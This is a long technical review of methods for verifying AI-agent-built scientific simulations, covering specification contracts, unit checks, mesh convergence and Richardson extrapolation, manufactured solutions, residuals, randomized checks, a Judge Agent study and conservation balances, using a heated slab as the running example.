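Song and colleagues corrected the extracted contracts in three steps. Each step improved the report's performance relative to the self-check, and once they had fixed every entry they could, the report was the better form of feedback for all three models. They conclude that the main open problem is extracting the specification. GPT-5.4 extracted the most accurate contracts of the seven models on average, but only 58 of its 220 contracts needed no correction, and it was still among the models that the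 report harmed most.

The verifier cannot detect a mistake that the code and the specification share. If the slab contract and the file both wrongly give a conductivity of 10, they agree and the check passes. The other two faults also pass if the specification contains them, although the verifier catches all three when the specification is correct. The verifier also does not check values that the contract leaves blank. If the conductivity is blank because the request never stated it, an invented value of 15 W/(m K) passes.

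In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the written guide their agents used to model an electrode that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. The guide detailed the equations, parameters and numerical methods. The researchers made four copies of it, each with one error, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8.

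| Planted error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reversed sign in a boundary condition | The solver failed, and the agent found the error |
| Wrong units in an empirical formula | Coefficients came out thirty times too large, and the agent rejected them |
| Missing term in a conservation law | The solver's equations became singular, and the agent needed a hint |
| Missing correction for diffusion in a porous material | Nobody noticed during the build |

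The agent found the first two errors unaided, and in both cases another passage of the guide contradicted the faulty one. The missing porous-material correction was the only error that the researchers had carried through every statement, example and derived number. The solver still converged and conserved charge almost exactly. A later step fitted the reaction rates to measurements and compensated for most of the error, so the finished model reproduced the experimental curve, but one fitted parameter was 41% lower than in every other build. There was only one run per error, but the pattern suggests that some repetition in a specification is useful. If the slab's specification named the alloy as well as its conductivity, a wrong conductivity could be detected because it would not match the alloy.

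Nobody planted the error in the welding workshop case. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote the specification from the published expert model and copied the wrong crane from it. One agent built its simulation to that specification and reported the crane, together with the cutting station, as the bottleneck. Comparing the agent's code with the specification would not have revealed the crane error.

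In practice, a person should read the specification before the agent writes code. The slab's contract is six lines long, and an engineer who knows the problem can check it without knowing MOOSE. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) recommends a similar order for data analysis, with the choice of helper functions as a separate step that a person can inspect before any code exists.

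### Units and dimensions

Some mistakes are visible without a specification because the units don't match. The slab's temperature rise is qL²/(8k). Its units are W/m³ times m², divided by W/(m K), which leaves kelvin. If an agent forgets to square the thickness, the result is in kelvin per metre, so it can't be a temperature difference.

A compiler can do this check if the programmer attaches units to the variables. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives the example of a program that subtracts mass times acceleration from a force. Both quantities are in newtons, so the compiler accepts the line. If the programmer writes velocity instead of acceleration, the compiler rejects the line before the program runs.

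Dimension checking is much weaker than comparing the code with the specification. It catches none of the three slab faults, because −200,000 W/m³ and 10 W/(m K) both have the correct units, and a missing boundary condition has no units to check. Unlike that comparison, though, it does not depend on reading the request correctly.

Scientists have long compared units by hand in equations but rarely do so in software, according to *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020), which describes CamFort, a tool that checks units in Fortran. One obstacle is having to label every variable with its unit. In a collection of small Fortran programs, CamFort could infer enough units from the variables already labelled to cut that work by about 80%. An agent could write the remaining labels, though a wrong label would weaken the check.

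Most simulation input files contain bare numbers, with units that are given only in the documentation or known only to the engineer. Song and colleagues' verifier compares such numbers literally, so it would flag a correct slab whose dimensions are in millimetres. A verifier could instead compare magnitudes, because a forgotten conversion often changes a value by a factor of a thousand or more. The workflow in *Reliability by Architecture* does this for permeability, which measures how easily fluid flows through rock. It converts the requested value to square metres and passes the input file if at least one permeability in it is within a factor of 12 of that value. This is enough to catch most unit errors, but it doesn't check which rock layer the value belongs to.

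### Giving the consistency checks to fixed code

*Reliability by Architecture*, a paper from Stanford, describes a workflow for simulating underground carbon dioxide storage with a program called GEOS. The language model interprets the request, extracts the parameters and writes the parts of the input file for which no rule exists. Fixed code handles the rest. It converts units, assigns materials to regions, and calculates starting pressures and well settings from the fluid's properties so that these values agree with one another.

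Before the solver starts, fixed code also checks whether the input file has a legal structure, whether its values are physically possible, and whether they match the request. A file can pass the first two checks and still describe the wrong experiment. During development, one request specified an injection of 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring. The language model wrote files with 10 or 5 kg/s and never stopped the injection. The simulations conserved mass, so they passed the mass-balance check, and only a comparison with the request exposed the error. In another test, the researchers gave the sealing rock above the reservoir the same permeability as the reservoir, and the simulation finished and passed every check on its results.

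The researchers tested this division of labour in 80 attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at two flow problems, 20 for each version of the workflow. With no help, five of 20 files had a valid structure. Documentation and example files raised that to 20 of 20, but the workflow accepted none of the resulting simulations, mainly because the starting state or the well pressures were wrong. With fixed code that only tidied the structure of the files, the workflow still accepted none. When fixed code also calculated the starting state and the well settings, the workflow accepted all 20. The researchers developed their rules on these same two problems, so the result shows that the rules work on problems they were written for, but it is little evidence of how the workflow would handle unfamiliar requests.

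The workflow also logs each default value that fixed code fills in, with a reason for it. This partly solves the problem of missing information, but the log leaves out values that the language model invented, because nothing in the finished file distinguishes them from requested ones.

In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, Zhou, Qian and Leung restricted the language model further. Their system, ESFlow, provides 24 tested tools for analysing climate model output, and the language model only decides which tools to use, in what order and with what settings. The tools themselves convert units and weight grid cells by area. Six language models attempted seven tasks four times each, both with the tools and by writing Python freely.

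| Outcome, of 168 runs | With the tools | Free Python |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference exactly | 137 | 9 |
| Silent error | 8 | 27 |
| Silent error after up to three rounds of self-repair | 8 | 66 |

The runs with tools contained no unit errors. Their eight silent errors were all wrong settings chosen by one small model, o4-mini. For example, it took "1985–1989" to mean two years instead of five. The tools' fixed code had prevented mistakes in method but not misreadings of the request. In free Python, the repair rounds got 61 crashed scripts to run, but 39 of those then gave plausible but wrong numbers. Zhou and colleagues caution that the results for free Python depend on the wording of the prompts, and that a tool can silently give wrong results if the climate model changes its output format.

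### Codes that hide their equations

The MOOSE verifier depends on an input file that states the equations piece by piece. Song and colleagues list other simulation languages that do this, including FEniCS, FreeFEM and FiPy, and the same kind of check could be built for them. The deal.II library exposes its equations only partly. In OpenFOAM, which many agents in current research use, the equations are in the solvers' source code rather than in the input files. The files an agent writes select a solver and supply its settings.

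For such programs, fixed code can still compare individual settings with the request, as the GEOS workflow does, but it covers only the settings its programmer thought to check. The Stanford researchers wrote 12 input files that each contradicted an explicit requirement, and all 12 passed the existing checks. A language model that then reviewed the files found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of 12 correct files and sent the other 11 to a person. A contract is safer in one respect, because it lists whatever the program could not interpret.

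Scripts for LAMMPS, the program for simulating moving atoms, are even harder to check, because the meaning of a command can depend on earlier commands. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) describes a system that checks the syntax of these scripts before running them and leaves the scientific judgement to an expert. The paper lists the lack of an automatic check on scientific correctness as its most pressing limitation. The lithium scripts in the Paimon study subtracted the motion of the wrong atoms, even though they contained only legal commands.

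When an agent writes its own solver in a general-purpose language, there may be no list of terms. Song and colleagues mention Lang-PINN, a system that recovers the equation from code that trains a neural network to solve it. Lang-PINN keeps the code only if that equation matches the one its own agent formulated, so the check still depends on that agent having understood the request. An engineer who can choose the software can avoid part of this difficulty by asking for the slab as a MOOSE or FEniCS file, where a missing heat source or a wrong conductivity is easy to find.

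## Were the equations solved accurately enough?

An input file can match every item in the request and still lead to a wrong number, as it did for the slab with three layers and the slab whose solver stopped after 20 passes. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) names three main sources of numerical error. Discretisation error comes from the finite mesh or time step, iterative error from stopping the solver early, and round-off error from storing numbers with limited digits. Engineers can estimate the first two without knowing the exact solution. They estimate discretisation error by solving the problem on several meshes, and iterative error by putting the answer back into the equations.

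### Estimating the error from three meshes

On a fine enough mesh, the error in a computed quantity f usually shrinks as a power of the mesh spacing h:

f(h) = f_exact + C hᵖ.

The exponent p is the order of the method. With a second-order method, halving the spacing divides the error by four. The equation has three unknowns (the exact value, C and p), so it takes three meshes to find them. Let the spacings be h, rh and r²h, and call the results f₁ on the finest mesh, f₂ on the middle one and f₃ on the coarsest. Subtracting one result from the next removes the exact value:

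f₂ − f₁ = C hᵖ (rᵖ − 1)

f₃ − f₂ = C hᵖ rᵖ (rᵖ − 1).

Dividing the lower line by the upper one leaves only rᵖ, so

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r.

This is the observed order. Once p is known, the upper line also gives the error that remains on the finest mesh, C hᵖ = (f₂ − f₁)/(rᵖ − 1). Subtracting that error from f₁ gives an estimate of the exact value:

f_exact ≈ f₁ − (f₂ − f₁)/(rᵖ − 1).

The technique is called Richardson extrapolation. According to Roy, Richardson used it to improve the calculated stresses in a masonry dam, starting from two solutions he had worked out by hand.

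Suppose a simulation gives 1.080, 1.020 and 1.005 on three meshes, each with half the spacing of the one before. Successive results differ by 0.060 and 0.015, a ratio of 4, so the observed order is ln 4/ln 2 = 2. The extrapolated value is 1.005 − 0.015/3 = 1.000, and the estimated error on the finest mesh is 0.005, or 0.5%.

The true value could lie on either side of the extrapolated one. Roy puts the chance that the true error exceeds the estimate at about 50%, which is too high for most engineering purposes. In 1994 Patrick Roache, a specialist in computational fluid dynamics, proposed the grid convergence index (GCI), which widens the estimate by a safety factor F:

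GCI = F × |f₂ − f₁| / (|f₁| (rᵖ − 1)).

Roache recommends F = 1.25 when three meshes confirm the expected order, and F = 3 when there are only two meshes and the order is assumed. In the example, the index is 1.25 × 0.015/(1.005 × 3), or about 0.62%. With only the two finest meshes, F would be 3 and the index would be about 1.5%. Roy cites two studies of fluid-flow problems in which the factor of 1.25 worked well, one of which used at least sixteen meshes per case.

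The order matters because the same difference between solutions on two meshes can mean very different errors. Roy considers two solutions that differ by 5%. The estimated error is 0.71% for a third-order method when the coarser mesh has twice the spacing of the finer one, but 9.1% for a first-order method when it has 1.5 times the spacing.

The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* applies the procedure to the fraction of the pressure that a supersonic inlet recovers. Three meshes gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order was 1.79 instead of the theoretical 2, probably because of shocks, stretched cells and the turbulence model. The extrapolated value was 0.97130 and the index was 0.10%. The guide also checks whether the index shrinks between meshes by the amount expected from the observed order, and it did to within 0.2%.

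For a mesh study, Roy recommends building the finest mesh first and removing every other grid line to make each coarser one, at least on structured meshes. In three dimensions, the two coarser meshes then have an eighth and a sixty-fourth as many cells as the finest, so they add little computing time. But the coarsest mesh may be too coarse for the error formula to hold.

### When the estimate fails

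The formula for f(h) leaves out smaller terms that are negligible only on a fine mesh, so Richardson extrapolation is accurate only there, as Phillips and Roy (2014) note. Lockard, at NASA, reports an earlier finding that in steady viscous flow the error often has to be as small as 0.1% before the expected order appears. The estimate is therefore least dependable when the error is large. Roy warns that no safety factor is sure to be large enough when the mesh is far too coarse.

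Sometimes the problem is visible in the three numbers. If the result changes more on the last refinement than on the one before, the observed order is negative. If the result goes up and then down, the formula for the order contains the logarithm of a negative number. An automated check can treat both cases as undecided.

Errors of different orders can cancel. Suppose the true value is 1.00 and the computed value is 1 + 0.03h − 0.01h², where h is the mesh spacing. Meshes with h = 2 and h = 1 both give 1.02. An engineer with only those two meshes would see no change and conclude that the error is zero, when it is 2%. A third mesh with h = 4 gives 0.96, so the engineer would know that something is wrong.

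The formula also assumes a smooth solution, which a flow with shocks doesn't have. The NPARC Alliance considers extrapolation invalid at the shock but still usable for quantities computed from the whole flow, such as the inlet's pressure recovery. Nominally second-order methods often drop to first order when the solution has a jump.

Some equations have more than one solution. Under a heavy enough load, a real straight column bends to one side, but staying straight also satisfies the equations exactly. A simulation can therefore converge to the straight solution on every mesh.

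Finally, the iterative solver has to converge in each run. Roy advises keeping the iterative and round-off errors at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error. If the slab's simple solver stops after 20 passes on grids of ten, twenty and forty layers, the mid-plane temperature rises are about 7.8, 2.5 and 0.6 K. The observed order is a plausible 1.5, but the extrapolated rise is −0.4 K. In this case the index, at about 200%, would reveal the problem.

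### Refining the three faulty slabs

The slab's mid-plane temperature rise is exact on any mesh with an even number of layers, so refinement would not change it. The average rise is a better test because computing it with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, introduces an error that shrinks as the mesh gets finer.

| Version | 10 layers | 20 layers | 40 layers | Observed order | Extrapolated | GCI |
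|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.250 K | 8.313 K | 8.328 K | 2 | 8.333 K | 0.08% |
| Source with the wrong sign | −8.250 K | −8.313 K | −8.328 K | 2 | −8.333 K | 0.08% |
| Conductivity entered as 10 | 16.500 K | 16.625 K | 16.656 K | 2 | 16.667 K | 0.08% |
| Left face insulated | 33.250 K | 33.313 K | 33.328 K | 2 | 33.333 K | 0.02% |

All three faults pass this check. The insulated slab has the smallest index, although its average rise is four times too large. The index measures only how far a result is from the fixed numerical value it approaches, and that value can differ from the true solution. The NPARC Alliance makes the same distinction.

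Mesh refinement does reveal the error in the three-layer slab. Meshes of 3, 9 and 27 layers, none of which has a point at mid-plane, give maximum temperature rises of 11.11, 12.35 and 12.48 K. The observed order of convergence is 2, and extrapolation gives the correct value of 12.5 K.

### Agents that run their own mesh studies

A mesh study is easy to automate because it is repetitive and follows fixed formulas. Oza and colleagues describe an earlier system, AI CFD Scientist, with a mesh-independence gate that checks the change in results between meshes against a threshold. A model that reads both images and text then judges whether the flow looks physically reasonable. The system's developers tried it on five tasks and tested the visual check on 16 planted failures, but these tests do not measure how many errors the mesh gate catches.

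In Oza and colleagues' own system, the language model can propose a finer mesh, but fixed code has to approve the refinement and limits its size. The inconclusive verdict on the supersonic step showed that somebody has to decide beforehand how much change is acceptable.

A threshold on only the change between meshes is easy to satisfy by accident. In the example with 1.080, 1.020 and 1.005, an agent could start on the coarsest mesh and reduce the spacing by only 5%. The result would change by about 0.7%, which passes a 1% threshold, but the error would still be about 7%. A safer check would require at least three meshes, fix the refinement ratio and compare the observed order of convergence with the theoretical one.

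### Testing the solver with a manufactured solution

Extrapolation works only if the solver's code is correct, which is least certain when an agent has just written it. Code verification needs a problem with a known answer, but most equations have few exact solutions, and those often leave out the difficult terms. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, mentions commercial flow codes whose developers claimed they were accurate based on textbook problems that did not involve the transport of momentum by the flow.

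In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester picks a solution, puts it into the equation and calculates the source term that would produce it. The code then solves the equation with that source on several meshes, and the tester compares each result with the chosen solution.

For the slab, a convenient choice is

T(x) = 300 K + 10 K × sin(πx/L).

It keeps both faces at 300 K. Putting it into k d²T/dx² + q = 0 gives the required source,

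q(x) = 10 K × k(π/L)² sin(πx/L),

which peaks at about 197,000 W/m³. The correct program gives mid-plane rises of 10.083, 10.021 and 10.005 K on ten, twenty and forty layers. The errors fall by a factor of four each time, as they should for a second-order method.

If the agent's program subtracts the source instead of adding it, the mid-plane is about 20 K too cold on every mesh. If the program ignores the conductivity it receives and always uses 10, the mid-plane is about 10 K too hot. A test with a manufactured solution exposes both solver mistakes because the error does not shrink as the mesh is refined. The test would miss the same mistakes in the slab's input data, because it uses its own source, conductivity and boundary values.

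The chosen solution has to exercise every term in the equation, but it does not have to be physically realistic. Roy recommends smooth functions, such as sines and exponentials, whose derivatives do not vanish and which keep the equation's terms similar in size. A parabola would be a poor choice for the slab because the finite-difference formula is exact for it and leaves no error to measure.

The test is very sensitive. Roache describes cases in which a less accurate formula at a single boundary point reduced the order of accuracy of the entire solution while barely changing the size of the error. In an early application, he and a colleague tested about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that nobody could realistically have checked by reading.

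Salari and Knupp measured how well manufactured solutions detect programming mistakes in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), a study at Sandia National Laboratories. In the experiment, which Roache describes in detail, Knupp secretly planted mistakes in a viscous-flow program that Salari had written and tested, and Salari then tested the altered versions with manufactured solutions. There were 21 cases, including one with no mistake and several in which the mistake lay outside the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or an error in post-processing. The tests found all ten mistakes that would affect accuracy and several less serious ones. They missed several formal mistakes that did not change the order of convergence, as the theory predicts. This is strong evidence, though Salari had written the program and knew it well.

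*Rigorous Code Verification* points out that a test of the order also misses some bugs that do affect the result, namely those whose error shrinks at the same rate as the method's normal error. Such a bug makes the result less accurate on any given mesh, but its error disappears as the mesh becomes finer. The test also works poorly with shocks and other jumps unless the tester takes special care.

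Deriving the source terms for complicated equations takes work, and a mistake in them makes a correct program look faulty. Symbolic algebra software does most of the derivation, and an agent could run it. Roache advises users not to assume that commercial, open-source or government codes have passed such tests, so testing can be worthwhile even when the agent uses an established solver.

### Putting the answer back into the equations

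Once the mesh is fixed, the simulation has to solve a set of algebraic equations, and checking a solution is much easier than finding it. The checker puts the computed values into the equations and calculates what is left over, called the residual.

Roy prefers the residual to a common alternative, which is to stop when the answer barely changes from one pass to the next. The slab's simple solver shows why. Between passes 20 and 21 the mid-plane rise grows by only 0.24 K, which looks like near-convergence, but the error is still 4.7 K. Multiplying the averaging rule for each point by two gives

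2Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁ − Tᵢ₊₁ = qh²/k = 1 K.

After 20 passes, the left side of the equation at mid-plane is only 0.53 K, so the residual there is 0.47 K. The unfinished temperature field is the exact solution for a slab whose heat source is 47% weaker at mid-plane.

This way of reading a residual is called backward error analysis. The backward error is the smallest relative change in the problem's data that would make the computed answer exact. If only the right-hand sides of the equations may change, the backward error is the largest residual divided by the largest right-hand side, which is 47% for the unfinished slab.

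A small backward error guarantees a small error in the answer only if the answer is not too sensitive to the data. The condition number κ measures this sensitivity. For a matrix A, it is the size of A multiplied by the size of its inverse, where "size" means the largest sum of absolute values along any row. With size measured in this way, and with changes only to the right-hand sides,

relative error in the answer ≤ κ × backward error.

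The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = y = 1. A program that returns x = 2 and y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by 0.0001. The backward error is 0.005%, but the answer is off by 100%. The condition number is about 40,000, so the bound allows an error of up to 200%. With x + y = 2 and x − y = 0, the condition number is 2, and the same residual would limit the error to 0.01%.

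The ten-layer slab has a condition number of 50, so the residual must be below 0.02% of the right-hand side to guarantee an error below 1%. The condition number grows with the square of the number of layers and reaches 500,000 for 1,000 layers, so a fixed stopping tolerance gives a weaker guarantee as the mesh becomes finer. The bound is a worst case, however. Roy reports that in a wide range of nonlinear flow problems, the iterative error fell at nearly the same rate as the residual.

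The residual detects the run that stopped after 20 passes but not the three faulty slabs, because a converged solution satisfies faulty equations as closely as it would the right ones.

### Checking with random numbers

Checking some calculations takes even less computation. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product with far fewer. To test whether C = AB, the checker fills a vector v with random zeros and ones, calculates A(Bv) and Cv, and compares them. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or about 3n² multiplications of numbers.

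The two vectors always agree if the product is right, and they differ with a probability of at least one half if it is wrong. When the product is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Once the other entries of v have been chosen, at most one of the two possible values of vⱼ makes the i-th entry of Dv zero, so at least one value makes the two vectors differ.

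For instance, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program returns 51 instead of 50. With v = (1, 0), A(Bv) and the returned matrix times v are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With v = (0, 1), they are (22, 50) and (22, 51), which reveals it. Twenty independent random draws of v would miss a wrong product less than once in a million times. For matrices with 10,000 rows, those twenty draws take about 0.6% of the multiplications needed to compute the product again. With ordinary computer arithmetic, the comparison needs a tolerance for round-off, so the check can miss errors smaller than the tolerance.

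In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory of checking a program's output. Proving that a program is right for every input is very hard, so their checker judges only the output for one given input, though it may run the program, as a black box, on other inputs. With high probability, the checker should accept if the program is always right and reject if this output is wrong. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be faster than any program that solves the problem. This forces it to work differently from the program, which makes it less likely to repeat the program's mistake.

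A program can return evidence that lets a reader check its answer without trusting the program or knowing how it found the answer. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12 and adds that 12 = 1 × 84 − 2 × 36. Dividing both numbers by 12 confirms that it is a common divisor. The equation shows that every common divisor of 84 and 36 also divides 12, so none can be larger.

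This guarantee is much stronger than that of most simulation checks because it covers every possible wrong output, but it requires an exact definition of the correct output. The algebra inside a simulation has such a definition, so an agent can use these checks to verify the algebra, but not to determine whether the matrices describe the slab in the request.

### The Judge Agent study

In March 2026, Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, combined many numerical checks in one system. A language model turns a request into a written specification, which also states the error tolerance. Before any solver runs, a component called the Judge puts the specification through five gates:

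- The units must be consistent.
- The boundary and initial conditions must be complete and compatible.
- The problem must be well-posed, meaning that a solution exists, is unique and changes continuously with the data, and the numerical method must be stable.
- The problem must have the right classification.
- The computation must be affordable at the resolution that the tolerance requires.

If a specification fails a gate, the language model can redesign it up to three times before the Judge rejects the problem. In a combustion problem with reactions at very different speeds, for example, the Judge rejected a time-stepping method that would have been unstable. After the run, an audit checks residuals, physical bounds, symmetry and conservation laws.

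The slab's three faults would probably pass the five gates, because their units are right and each faulty slab has exactly one solution. But if an agent insulated both faces, the heat could not escape and no steady solution would exist, so the well-posedness gate should reject the problem.

Twelve scientists from different institutions each submitted six problems they had already solved. A coordinator from outside Yang's company collected all 72 before the system ran any of them, and the scientists compared the results with their own solutions.

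| Difficulty | Tasks | Correct with the Judge | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Standard | 30 | 27 | 17 |
| Research-level | 24 | 19 | 7 |
| All | 72 | 64 (89%) | 38 (53%) |

The 89% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 95%. Of the eight tasks without a correct result, the Judge rejected three because they were ill-posed and two because their wording was ambiguous. Two others ran out of memory, and only one gave a wrong answer. The well-posedness gate mattered most, since removing it alone reduced the number of correct results from 64 to 50. The audit flagged six of the 64 correct results, and consultation resolved five of the flags.

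Yang's main claim is that the Judge cut silent failures from 42% to 1.5% across 134 cases: the 72 outside tasks, 12 development problems that Yang used to design the checks, and 50 cases designed to make the system fail. The 42% figure is hard to reconstruct.

| Cases | Number | Failures without the Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Development problems | 12 | 5 (42%) |
| Outside tasks | 72 | 34 (47%) |
| Adversarial cases | 50 | Not reported |
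| All, according to Yang | 134 | 56 (42%) |

For the total to be right, 17 of the 50 adversarial cases (34%) must have failed without the Judge. That would be a lower failure rate than on the ordinary problems, which is odd for cases meant to be harder. Yang never reports these results, so the 42% given for all 134 cases may just be the rate for the 12 development problems. The 34 failures among the outside tasks may not all have been silent either, because two tasks ran out of memory even with the Judge, and running out of memory causes a visible error.

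The 1.5% figure has a similar problem. It represents two undetected failures in 134 cases, but the list of adversarial cases includes three that the audit missed, which would make the rate 2.2%. The study's default language model is also listed as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the methods but Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the supplement.

Yang is the study's sole author and the founder of the company that develops the system, and acknowledges this as a significant conflict of interest. Three outside researchers repeated the 12 development problems and got correct results on all of them, but success was most likely on those problems. The study's best evidence is the comparison on the 72 outside tasks, which suggests that ordinary numerical checks can prevent many failures, though no independent group has repeated it yet.

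The system's error bounds also depend on the specification. If a wrong specification passes the gates, the error bound describes the distance to the solution of the wrong problem. Given 20 deliberately ambiguous or incomplete requests, the language model wrote wrong equations for four. Yang reports in one passage that the Judge caught all four and in another that it catches 75% of such errors.

The two failures that Yang counts as undetected both occurred near a bifurcation, a point where a small change in conditions makes the system switch from one kind of solution to another. One was a buckling problem like the column, where the simulation kept the symmetric solution. The other was a flow near a critical speed, where the simulation followed the wrong branch. Near a bifurcation, the sensitivity to the data grows without limit, so the error bound becomes too wide to be useful. Yang proposes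 changing the parameters by 5%, solving again and flagging the result if the solution changes by more than half, but has not implemented or tested this.

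## Does the result obey physical laws, and has the simulation settled?

Mass and energy must balance in any correct result, so an engineer can test a result against conservation laws without knowing the right answer. Results must also stay within physical limits. For example, a density can't be negative. Simulations that follow a system through time also need a check that they have settled, because their early output depends on the chosen starting state. All these checks work on the output, so they also suit programs such as OpenFOAM, whose input files don't state the equations.

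### Conservation balances

To set up a balance, the checker draws a boundary around a region and adds up everything that crosses it. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Solution Consistency* gives the example of a closed duct, which has to conserve the flow passing through it. In a steady state, whatever enters the region or arises inside it has to leave again. While the system is still changing, some of it stays inside, and the balance becomes

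inflow + generation − outflow = rate of change of the stored amount.

Suppose the slab starts at a uniform 300 K and has a heat capacity of 4 million joules per cubic metre per kelvin, about that of steel. It generates 20,000 W per square metre of its area. After 200 seconds, about 14,000 W/m² leaves through the faces and the other 6,000 W/m² is still warming the slab. A check that compared only generation with outflow would report a 30% imbalance in a correct run.

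Oza and colleagues met the same situation in a simulation of gas entering a channel at twice the speed of sound, with a step in the channel's floor. At the end of the run, the outflow was 16% below the inflow. By a simple estimate, the gas behind a shock at that speed needs at least 82% of the channel's height to get through, and the step left only 80%. The shock therefore moved upstream, and mass built up behind it.

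For such flows, their check calculates a mass residual at every time step n:

rⁿ = (Mⁿ − Mⁿ⁻¹)/Δt + Φⁿ.

M is the mass in the channel, Δt is the time step and Φ is the outflow minus the inflow. The check divides r by the larger of the two flows and requires the ratio to stay below one part in a million. In this run the ratio never exceeded six parts in 100 billion. A test that required equal inflow and outflow would have rejected this run, even though it conserved mass almost perfectly.

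But a residual this small is weak evidence of accuracy. The solver updates the mass in each cell from the flows across the cell's faces, so the total mass balances to within round-off even on a coarse mesh. Oza and colleagues point out that the check can detect a missing boundary flow, a spurious source or a faulty restart, but not discretisation error.

### A motor that creates energy

A balance can expose an error that a comparison with measurements misses. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave agents descriptions of devices and recorded data, and asked them to build models from standard components. One device was a battery driving an electric motor under load. Its data came from a hidden simulation with noise added.

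One agent's model of a motor reproduced the current and speed almost to within the noise and passed five tests the agent had never seen. But over twenty seconds, the modeled motor took in 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy.

In a motor of this type, a single constant k links speed ω to voltage (kω) and current i to torque (ki). Electrical power (voltage times current) and mechanical power (torque times speed) therefore both equal kωi, so the conversion conserves energy. The agent had fitted two separate constants, 0.614 for the voltage and 1.158 for the torque, and their ratio is the factor of 1.885 by which the energy grew. The data couldn't reveal the mistake because the model's battery voltage, resistance and inductance were too low by nearly the same factor as its voltage constant, which left the current and speed unchanged.

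Frochte and Schmidt compared the electrical and mechanical power in 68 models, and only this one failed. But in 64 of them, the agent had used a library component with a single constant, so the powers had to match. The agent had built the coupling itself in only four models, so the single failure doesn't mean that agents rarely make such errors when they can.

### Bounds and limiting cases

In almost any flow, density, pressure and absolute temperature must stay positive. Other bounds follow from the equation. According to *On the performance of high-order finite elements with respect to maximum principles* (2011), if heat only spreads by conduction and no part of the body absorbs it, the lowest steady temperature lies on the boundary. No point in the slab can therefore be colder than 300 K. While a body is still warming up, the lowest temperature may instead be in the starting state, according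 to *A numerical methodology for enforcing maximum principles and the non-negative constraint* (2012).

A numerical solution can violate such a bound even though the exact solution obeys it. A violation therefore shows that something is wrong, but the cause may be the mesh rather than the input file. The second paper presents a method to prevent these violations on general meshes.

A limiting case is a simplified version of the problem with a known answer. The NPARC Alliance gives the example of low-speed flow around a closed body, which should produce no drag if the fluid has no viscosity. For the slab, an engineer could switch off the heat source and hold the faces at 300 K and 400 K. The heat flow should then be 20 × 100/0.1 = 20,000 W/m². A file with a conductivity of 10 would give 10,000 W/m², and one with the left face insulated would give zero. This test would not detect the reversed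 source, because the source is switched off.

### The three faulty slabs

The limiting case needs a second run. Checks on the original output cost less but find fewer of the slab's faults.

| Version | Heat leaving, both faces | Balance with the source in the code | Balance with the requested source | No point below 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20,000 W/m² | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Source with the wrong sign | −20,000 W/m² | Pass | **Flag** | **Flag** |
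| Conductivity entered as 10 | 20,000 W/m² | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Left face insulated | 20,000 W/m² | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If the heat source has the wrong sign, the simulated slab absorbs 20,000 W/m² and the same amount flows in through its surfaces, so the energy balance holds when it is computed from the code's own values. The balance check detects the error only if it uses the source specified in the request. The temperature bound also detects it, because the middle of the slab is at 287.5 K, which is colder than the surfaces.

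The heat balance misses the other two faults because it includes neither the conductivity nor the split of heat between the faces. Using more information from the request would expose them. Calculating the heat flows from the temperature gradient and the requested conductivity of 20, instead of reading them from the solver, would give 40,000 W/m² leaving the slab with the wrong conductivity. Checking the left face's temperature would show 350 K instead of 300 K on the insulated slab. Oza and colleagues' system makes a similar comparison when it confirms that the gas entered the channel at Mach 2.

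A balance calculated entirely from the run's own numbers tests only whether the run is consistent with itself. A factory model with the wrong machine capacity would pass this test because it still conserves parts. The behavioural checks in the factory study had this limitation, and Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira report that the checks caught only 11 of the 45 planted faults.

### Has the simulation settled?

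The heat balance does flag the slab whose solver stopped after 20 passes, before the slab had settled, since only about 14,000 W/m² leaves it. That number matches the slab after 200 seconds of warming because, with the heat capacity assumed above, each pass of this simple solver is equivalent to a time step of 10 seconds.

Turbulent flows and moving molecules keep fluctuating, so a simulation of them has settled when its averages stop changing, which is harder to recognise than a constant value. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (Scandurra, Alexias and de Villiers, 2025) reports that analysts typically judge this by looking at a plot, or discard a fixed share of the data, such as the first 10% or 20%. Judging by eye is subjective, and discarding a fixed share doesn't work reliably across different flows.

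Their method starts with the latest sample and works backwards, calculating the mean of the samples included so far and its standard error. Adding samples reduces the standard error until the calculation reaches the start-up phase, where different values increase the standard error again. The useful data begin where the standard error is lowest. These data then have to pass two tests. The confidence interval of their mean must be narrow enough, and a straight line fitted to them must rise or fall by less than a set tolerance over the whole period. The second test catches a slow drift that the confidence interval can miss.

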